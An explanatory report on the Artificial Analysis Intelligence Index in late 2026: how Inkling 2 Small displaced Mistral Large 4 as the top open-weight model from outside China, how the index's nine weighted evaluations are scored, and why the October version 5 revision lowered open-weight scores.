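# Inkling 2 Small, Mistral Large 4 and the ranking of open-weight AI models outside China

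## The ranking of 5 November 2026 and the terms it uses

Inkling 2 Small is a large language model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab introduced on 5 November 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. On the day of its release, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave it 31 on its Intelligence Index, a composite score from 0 to 100. It replaced Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral that had scored 26, as the leader among open-weight models developed outside China. Mistral Large 4 had led for one week.

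Inkling 2 Small could not take over the position that day, because nobody outside Thinking Machines could download it yet. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) says that the developer's plan to release the weights "would make it the highest-scoring open weights model developed outside China" on "current rankings". Artificial Analysis classed the model as proprietary at launch and described the release date as unconfirmed, but *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026) says the company intended to publish the full weights the following week, once outside testers had finished their safety work.

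### The three organisations

Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its business as "independent analysis of AI models and hosting providers". It runs models through a fixed set of evaluations and publishes the results, along with measurements of speed and price. Its main figure, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the material is English text. The firm's methodology acknowledges that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", but expresses confidence that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison. Developers seem to value favorable results from the firm. Thinking Machines put its model's score of 31 in the second paragraph of its announcement, and Mistral quoted its results on two of the firm's other indexes, for coding agents and for cybersecurity, when it released its model.

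Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company raised a record $2 billion in seed funding in 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released any model or product. It then became known for Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. Axios describes the company as betting that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customize. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters (*Inkling*, 2026). Two weeks later it released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, more than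 twice as many as the first Inkling-Small.

Mistral is a Paris company led by chief executive Arthur Mensch. In September 2026 it closed a €3 billion funding round at a valuation above €21 billion, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分*, 2026). It sells mainly to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own servers and keep their data under their own jurisdiction, which it markets as "sovereign AI". Nolan reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) that the company was pitching Mistral Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

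### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which IBM describes as "the numerical settings an AI model learns during training". Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests and get answers, and the developer can change the price, restrict the service or end it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face. An organisation can then fine-tune the model on its own data and run it on machines it controls.

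Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, complained that Mistral had published the weights of an earlier model, Mistral Large 3, but "kept training data under wraps". Outsiders could run the model but could not see what it was trained on. Open-weight models also come with licences, some of which allow much more than others.

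Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and developers charge by the million tokens. Inkling 2 Small costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $2 and $10. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens for an average task in the Intelligence Index, which costs about 15 cents, but Artificial Analysis puts the total cost per task at $1.18. On these figures, most of the cost is for input. A model that works in many steps has to reread its instructions, files and earlier work each time.

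Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4 are both mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing mechanism that picks a few of them for each token. In Mistral Large 4, each token passes through 4 of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. ("Le Chonk" is Mistral's nickname for the model.) A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights it holds, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, while Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion and 17 billion.

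The total number of parameters determines how much hardware is needed to run a model, because all the experts have to be in memory when any of them may be needed for the next token. At one byte per weight, Inkling 2 Small takes up roughly 600 gigabytes, so an average laptop can't run it, even though anyone is allowed to download and run it. The number of active parameters roughly determines how much computation each token takes, and Inkling 2 Small needs about a third as much as Mistral Large 4.

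### Effort, agentic tasks and harnesses

Most current models reason at length before they answer, and an effort setting controls how long. Mistral Large 4 offers low, medium and high. Other developers use names such as "max" or "xhigh", and Artificial Analysis usually prints the setting in brackets after the model's name. The setting can change a model's score by much more than the 5 points that separate Inkling 2 Small from Mistral Large 4. Artificial Analysis (2026), announcing version 5 of the index, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

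Much of the index consists of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. One example is AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's own evaluation of office work. The model receives a business assignment and a set of source files (spreadsheets, Slack exports, interview transcripts, board papers). It works inside an isolated computer with no internet connection, where it can run commands and write code. It has up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents. To submit them, it must call a particular tool and list where each file is, and work left anywhere else does not count.

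A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, instructions and limit on turns. Artificial Analysis has its own, Stirrup, which it uses for several of the evaluations in the index. A model may do better in one harness than in another, so the firm's separate index of coding agents names both the model and the harness, for instance Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's Antigravity CLI or Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

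### Five weeks in October and November

The models, the index and the availability of weights all changed in the few weeks around the ranking of 5 November.

- 6 October: Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 on version 4.3.2 of its index.
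- 23 October: Moonshot AI began to serve Kimi K3.1 Pro from its own platform. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quoted its promise to release the full weights by 4 November.
- 27 October: Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the Intelligence Index, with new and harder evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 55 on the old version, got 46 on the new one.
- 29 October: Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face. They belonged to an improved model, which had had three more weeks of training since the preview, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.
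- 4 November: Moonshot's date for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) listed it among the open-weight systems.
- 5 November: Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small through Tinker, with closed weights.
- About 11 November: Thinking Machines released the weights.

The preview's score of 38 and the later score of 26 for Mistral Large 4 come from different versions of the index, so they do not show a decline. The table below uses version 5 throughout, including the minor revision 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis used to score Inkling 2 Small. The figure for the leading closed model comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, when Google was offering the model only to selected users.

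| Model | Developer | Weights on 5 November 2026 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Due the day before | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Pending | 31 |
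| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 26 |

Inkling 2 Small scored 5 points above Mistral Large 4, the model it was to displace, 1 point below two Chinese models, 15 below a third and 28 below the best closed model. By 18 November two newer closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the first two places, and Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), put Gemini 4 Neon third with 61, "1 point ahead" of Gemini 4 Carbon. That gives Carbon 60, but the firm had published a score of 59 for it three weeks earlier. If a score can move by a point between two articles, the 1-point gap between Inkling 2 Small and the two Chinese models at 32 does not mean much, though its 5-point lead over Mistral Large 4 is more reliable.

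### "Highest-scoring", "open weights", "outside China"

The claim depends on three terms, and each of them is looser than it sounds.

"Highest-scoring" means highest on one weighted average, and two models with similar averages can have very different scores on individual tests. Artificial Analysis compared Inkling 2 Small with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, a closed model with a similar overall score. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's change, Inkling 2 Small got 25% and the Claude model 11%. The Claude model did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, with 30% to Inkling 2 Small's 13%. The index is therefore very little help in choosing between the two for programming.

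"Open weights" covers both files that are already online and files that a developer has promised. Artificial Analysis has not always treated promised weights the same way. When it launched version 5, it named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model, with a note that the weights were not yet out, though its page for the model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, had used the label "Proprietary model". Moonshot's launch announcement on its Kimi site simply called the model open-weight. Artificial Analysis was stricter with Inkling 2 Small, which could not take first place until its weights were released. Under that rule, Mistral Large 4 was still first on 5 November and stayed first until the files appeared.

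"Outside China" refers to where the developer is based. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) separated open-weight models from "China-based AI labs", which then filled its entire top ten, from those made by labs elsewhere. Others have grouped models differently, and the choice affects which model ranks first. Mistral claimed the best open model built in the West, a category that includes American models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) used a narrower category, models from outside both the United States and China, which excludes Inkling 2 Small. A model developed outside China can also be trained on data from Chinese models. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for the last phase of training the first Inkling.

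## How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index computes a score

Inkling 2 Small's 31 and Mistral Large 4's 26 are weighted averages of nine test results. Artificial Analysis puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Here s is a model's result on one test and w is that test's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. In version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis sorts the tests into four categories and gives each category a quarter of the total weight.

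| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Index points for one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | 0.15 |
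| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Under 0.01 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column shows each test's weight divided by its number of tasks, which is the gain from solving one more task completely on every attempt.

Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model architectures, calculated category scores from the results that Artificial Analysis publishes. On 2 November, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The plain average of the four is 26.05, which rounds to the official score of 26. Raschka warns against rebuilding totals this way, because some published results change after Artificial Analysis has fixed the official score.

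Tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis. They are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, the CritPt subset and AA-Omniscience. Anyone can download the tasks in the other four tests, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

### Knowledge work

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes an evaluation of 91 office-work tasks, divided among four simulated projects, each several weeks long, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. A model starts each task without seeing its earlier work. For some later tasks, Artificial Analysis supplies standard versions of the earlier documents so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the project.

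A judge grades each submission against a rubric of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the model found a requirement hidden in the source files and reached the right conclusion. A judge also compares the submission with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for the presentation. The test has no pass mark. The judges are a panel of three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of the three decides any given check or comparison, and the mixed panel limits the advantage a model might get from a judge of its own family.

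Artificial Analysis combines these results into an Elo rating for each model. Elo ratings come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The firm turns the rubric results into artificial matches between models, adds the judges' comparisons, and finds the ratings that best fit the wins and losses. Its statistical method, Crowd-BT, allows for judges who sometimes prefer the weaker submission. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000 by definition.

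An Elo rating isn't a percentage, so the firm converts it before averaging:

s = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating below 500 counts as 0 and one above 2500 as 100. Inkling 2 Small's rating of 1527 becomes 51.35. At a weight of 15%, that adds 7.7 points to the model's index score, a quarter of its total. Artificial Analysis's choice of limits affects the score. With an upper limit of 2000, the same rating would have added 10.3 points.

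Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, so later changes to the public rating don't affect the model's index score. Ratings on the public AA-Briefcase page drift a little as new models enter the comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, led with 1812 on 27 October and later with 1811.

AutomationBench-AA comes from the software company Zapier. A model has up to 50 turns to complete an office task that involves several simulated applications, such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. A program, rather than a judge, then inspects the final state of the applications to check which objectives the model achieved and whether it broke any guardrails. Breaking one guardrail reduces the score for the task to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of objectives completed.

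GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can work from long professional documents. The 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages. The model receives the full text, plus images of the pages if it accepts images, and answers in one turn without tools. Each task has a list of criteria, almost 13 on average, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, checks the answer against each one separately. It is not given the document or the name of the model that answered. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. If the chances were independent, a model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about a quarter of the time. The best result at the launch of version 5 was 33%.

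### Coding

In FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding-agent company Cognition, a model has to change the code of a real open-source project well enough for a maintainer to merge the change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presented the first version, reported that more than 20 open-source developers had built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria covered correctness, style and the quality of the tests the model wrote.

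Hidden tests and a rubric determine each attempt's score, with GPT-6 Luna judging the attempt against the rubric. An attempt gets zero if it fails any "blocking" check or if the model looked up the project's own solution. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* puts the score of any other attempt between 70% and 100%, depending on the lesser checks. Inkling 2 Small's 25% on this test therefore means that between 25% and 36% of its attempts passed every blocking check.

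Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors developed it. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists its fields as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Examples of tasks are "freecad-impeller", "satb-audio-transcription" and "payments-pipeline-fix". The model has up to 500 steps, and it passes a task only if its work passes all of that task's automated tests, which run where the model can't reach them.

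Terminal-Bench has few tasks partly because its developers remove some. For version 4.0, they removed eight: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions were public and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also repaired 19. The scores of 5 November come from version 4.0, which still had some faults. Artificial Analysis noted that version 4.1 later corrected automated tests that had rejected valid solutions.

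### Science

Terminal-Bench-Science works like Terminal-Bench 4.0, but its tasks are research workflows that scientists wrote and reviewed. Of the 70 tasks, 19 are in the life sciences, 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 in engineering and 8 in the earth sciences. The model has up to 1,000 steps and again must pass every test to get credit. The tasks make up 15% of the index, so each counts for more than 20 HLE-Diamond questions.

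CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems, but the index uses only 40 of them. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, because those no longer distinguished between the best models. It also reports results on the full set, which can't be used in the index formula. Those results will usually be higher because they include the easier problems.

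A model works on a CritPt problem on an isolated computer, where it can run Python code. It has 50 turns to submit its derivation and a final answer, which may be a number, a formula or a piece of code. A server run by the CritPt team marks the answer right or wrong. A model scores zero on a problem if it runs out of turns or if its provider's safety filter blocks the problem.

### General knowledge and a worked example

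HLE-Diamond is a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Half of the selected questions mainly require reasoning and half mainly require knowledge. Models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with the official one. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include an image. A model that can't read images gets only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still marks it on all 1,000, which can lower its index score by up to 2.7 points.

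AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5.6 Luna grades every answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Two figures from the test enter the index. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and it has a weight of 10%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of, for example, declining. The index uses 100 minus this rate, with a weight of 5%:

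Contribution = 0.10 × accuracy + 0.05 × (100 − hallucination rate)

Artificial Analysis published both figures for Inkling 2 Small and its predecessor Inkling-Small.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Calculation | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 32% | 61% | 0.10 × 32 + 0.05 × 39 | 5.15 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 34% | 27% | 0.10 × 34 + 0.05 × 73 | 7.05 |

Inkling 2 Small gained 1.9 points over Inkling-Small, 0.2 from answering more questions correctly and 1.7 from a lower hallucination rate. Inkling-Small attempted about 2,310 of the 3,000 questions and got 960 right and about 1,245 wrong. Inkling 2 Small attempted about 1,590 and got 1,020 right and about 535 wrong.

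Declining to answer is useful when it means that people who rely on the model's answers see fewer errors. Inkling 2 Small got 64% of the questions it attempted right, against 42% for Inkling-Small, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. But the formula gives a lot of credit for declining. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would have an accuracy of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0, and would score 5 points, almost as many as Inkling-Small got with 960 correct answers.

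### Repeated attempts, margin of error and version 5.0.1

When a model attempts a task three or five times, Artificial Analysis averages the results, so a model that solves the task in one attempt out of three gets a third of the credit. The extra attempts reduce the effect of luck. On four of the nine tests, including AA-Briefcase, a model has only one attempt at each task.

Artificial Analysis publishes confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase. For the 15 leading models, they range from about ±7 to ±12 Elo points, which is less than 0.1 point on the index. Most of the uncertainty in the index comes from the tests with few tasks. Solving four more CritPt problems on every attempt would raise a model's index score by one point, which is the gap between Inkling 2 Small and the two Chinese models at 32.

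The task counts also allow a rough estimate of the margin of error for the whole index. If the tasks are a random sample of the tasks the test-makers could have set, ordinary sampling statistics give a model that scores around 30 a 95% margin of between 1 and 2.5 points either way, depending on how often repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. For the difference between two such models, the margin would be a little over 3 points at most. It is probably smaller, because both models take the same tests and a hard task tends to be hard for both. By this estimate, the five-point lead over Mistral Large 4 is too large to be due to chance, but the one-point gap to the Chinese models could easily be.

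The estimate excludes grading errors, which can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grader models in version 4.1.1 of the index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

Version 5.0.1 was another change of this kind. CritPt had made its grading more robust, so Artificial Analysis regraded all models on that test. Artificial Analysis lists no other change from version 5.0. CritPt has a weight of 10%, so a model's result on it would have to move by 10 percentage points to shift its index score by one point. Because the published score is rounded, a much smaller move can be enough to change it. This may be why Gemini 4 Carbon had 59 points in October and 60 in November. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.2.

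### What a composite score hides

The weights are a matter of judgment, and Artificial Analysis has changed them several times in 2026. In January each of the four categories counted for 25%. In June the firm gave 34% to agentic work and 18% to general knowledge. By September, version 4.3 gave 30% each to agentic work and general knowledge and 20% each to coding and science. Version 5 returned to equal weights. Applying the September weights to Raschka's category scores for Mistral Large 4, with knowledge work in place of agentic work, gives the model 28 instead of 26.

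Epoch AI combines around 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model without setting weights by hand. It uses the pattern of results to estimate how capable each of about 200 models is and how difficult each benchmark is. This removes one arbitrary choice, but Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities "over-simplified".

When version 5 of the index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total score but led only three of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points lower overall but had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

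Effort settings affect scores even more than weights do. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. The range is 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that both of these ranges had widened since version 4.3. A reasoning model may write as many tokens as its developer's limit allows, so a high score can reflect a more capable model, more reasoning or both.

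Effort settings complicate comparisons between open and closed models. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 27 points higher than Inkling 2 Small but costs more. At low effort, its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, while Inkling 2 Small scores 31 and costs $1.18. The closed model is then both better and slightly cheaper, at least for customers who pay the developers' prices instead of running the weights on their own machines.

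A higher score also does not show why one model is better than another. Raschka points out that architecture, training data, later stages of training, tool use and reasoning settings can all affect the result. A model is ranked only if Artificial Analysis has scored it on the current version of the index. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total score for version 5. Many of the others are presumably too old to compete for first place, but "highest-scoring" still means only the highest among the models with a score.

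Finally, the index leaves out many abilities. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists separate tests of legal work, medical records, health conversations, interactive 3D scenes, video made with code, and the way models communicate. The firm also has a multilingual index that covers 16 languages, including French, German and Arabic. None of these results affects the Intelligence Index, which relies mostly on English text, so a company that wants a model to draft contracts in French learns little from it. Inkling 2 Small and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort both score 31 on the index, but in the test of video made with code, Inkling 2 Small has an Elo rating of 1020 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has one of 899.

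## How the October 2026 revision of the index changed open-weight scores

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The preview of Mistral Large 4 dropped from 38 to 25 that day, although Mistral had not changed the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model, stayed at 58. Several smaller revisions earlier in the year had already lowered most scores.

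### From version 4 to version 5

Artificial Analysis often drops a test once it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. For version 4.0, in January, it removed MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), and added AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA (a test of office work). The changes came faster from June onwards, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

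| Version | Date | Tests out | Tests in | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 18% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 45% |
| 5 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | 60% |

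Of the tests the revision removed, IFBench checks whether a model follows instructions, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, SciCode tests scientific programming, and AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents.

In June, the only tests in version 4.1 of the index with private questions or answers were AA-Omniscience, weighted at 12%, and CritPt, at 6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase at 15% and raised the weights of the other two. Artificial Analysis said it wanted to make the index harder for AI labs to game. It had planned to save such changes for version 5, but brought some forward because the leading models were improving quickly.

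The last increase, from 45% to 60%, came entirely from FrontierCode, because the two other new tests are public. The three new tests and the harder version of CritPt make up half of the index. The other half consists of tests that were already in it in September, though the firm replaced some of the AA-Omniscience questions.

### Scores before and after

Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French outlet ActuIA, gives the widest count of the losses, reporting that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Artificial Analysis's own figures support the main examples. Its *Mistral* page lists the Mistral Large 4 preview at 25. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version, 3 points behind the leader, which puts Claude Opus 5.5's earlier score at 58. The new category weights explain only about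 2 of the 13 points that the Mistral preview lost, so most of the fall came from changes to the tests.

Inkling-Small fell much further, from 40 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026) to 13 in November. Version 5 probably accounts for only about half of that drop, because Grok 4.3, a closed model, had already fallen from 38 in the summer to 25 in September.

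The table below shows how the two September revisions affected the scores of models that their developers had not changed. The summer scores come from versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 and include figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* and *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*. The September scores come from version 4.3. Most are from Artificial Analysis' announcement, and Grok's are from *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3*.

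| Model | Weights | Summer | September | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | 51 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 61 | 53 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 55 | 42 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Open | 53 | 36 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 52 | 38 | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 38 | 25 | 34% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Open | 20 | 11 | 45% |

Weaker models generally lost a larger share of their scores, whether their weights were open or closed. The best comparison is between the closed GPT-5.6 Luna and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which Willison noted in August were a point apart. Luna lost 14 points and DeepSeek lost 17. Mistral Small 4 continued to fall after September, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* page now lists its score as 4.

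### Two measures of the gap

Artificial Analysis reported that version 5 widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. Le Fil IA reported that the gap widened from 12 points to 26. Both are right because the two publications count different models as open.

| Best open-weight model | Gap before version 5 | Gap on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights pending | 58 − 55 = 3 | 58 − 46 = 12 |
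| Best model with released weights | 58 − 46 = 12 | 58 − 32 = 26 |

The first measure is useful for judging how good a model open-weight developers can build. Only the second was useful to a company that needed to download a model on 27 October. Kimi's weights were due by 4 November, so the larger figure was likely to be out of date within days.

The 3-point gap was recent. In June, the best open-weight models scored 44 on version 4.1, 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 16 behind Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time.

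### Contamination, weakness or a stretched scale

One explanation for the fall is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a known test by training it on similar tasks, without copying any questions. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, argued that version 5's private questions had removed points that developers gained by optimizing for public ones, and that the open models themselves had not become worse.

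Kimi K3.1 Pro's results fit poorly with this. The next table compares the model with Claude Opus 5.5 on the four tests that were new or substantially harder in version 5.

| Test | Questions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
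| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |

These tests account for nearly all of the 12-point gap, and the two public ones contribute more to it than the two private ones. The models are almost level on the five older tests, even though private tests carry 70% of the weight among them. Kimi should have done badly on those older tests if its earlier score had depended on leaked questions.

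Contamination could still have raised open models' scores on the public tests that Artificial Analysis removed. A new public test can reveal this just as a private one can, because developers have had little time to train on it. HLE-Diamond is a partial exception, since the original Humanity's Last Exam was public long before October. A model that had memorized the original should have had an advantage on HLE-Diamond, yet Kimi was 31 points behind.

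Another possibility is that open models are worse at the kind of work that version 5 added. Most of the open-weight models Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of long research tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 13%, 50 points behind the leader. The hidden questions in FrontierCode, a private coding test, hurt the same model far less. It got 28%, slightly more than the closed Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 18 points higher on the whole index.

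However, it is hard to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is poor at science or Moonshot trained it on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi scored 67% on that test, twice its score on Terminal-Bench-Science, although the two tests use the same harness and marking. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

A model with neither problem can also lose ground when the tests get harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a simple relation between a model's capability and its score, which is usually written as:

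Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a is 1 and two models have capabilities of 3 and 1. On a test of difficulty 0, they score 95% and 73%. On a test of difficulty 2, they score 73% and 27%. The gap between the same two models grows from 22 points to 46.

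Closed models' scores at different effort settings suggest that this stretching was large in version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. Both settings use the same weights, so contamination can't explain why the score at low effort fell 10 points more than the score at maximum effort. Stretching this large could explain most of the Mistral preview's fall.

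Stretching the scale can't explain Kimi's fall from 55 to 46. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 53, below the 55 that Kimi later got on nearly the same tests, but on version 5 Astra leads Kimi by 57 to 46. Stretching a scale moves models further apart without changing their order, so the new tests must measure something that Astra does better.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published two months before version 5, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such reversals. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI development. In each era, a closed lab makes an advance and moves ahead, then other labs work out how and catch up, partly by training on its models' outputs. They found that open models had caught up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. If they are right, a wider gap after a change of tests is normal and likely to shrink.

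### Evidence that would decide between them

One check is to compare the Mistral preview with closed models that had similar scores on version 4.3.2. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists those two models at 37 and 38 on that version. If both also score about 25 on version 5, the preview's fall had little to do with its being an open model. If they score well above 30, contamination or a particular weakness becomes a more likely explanation.

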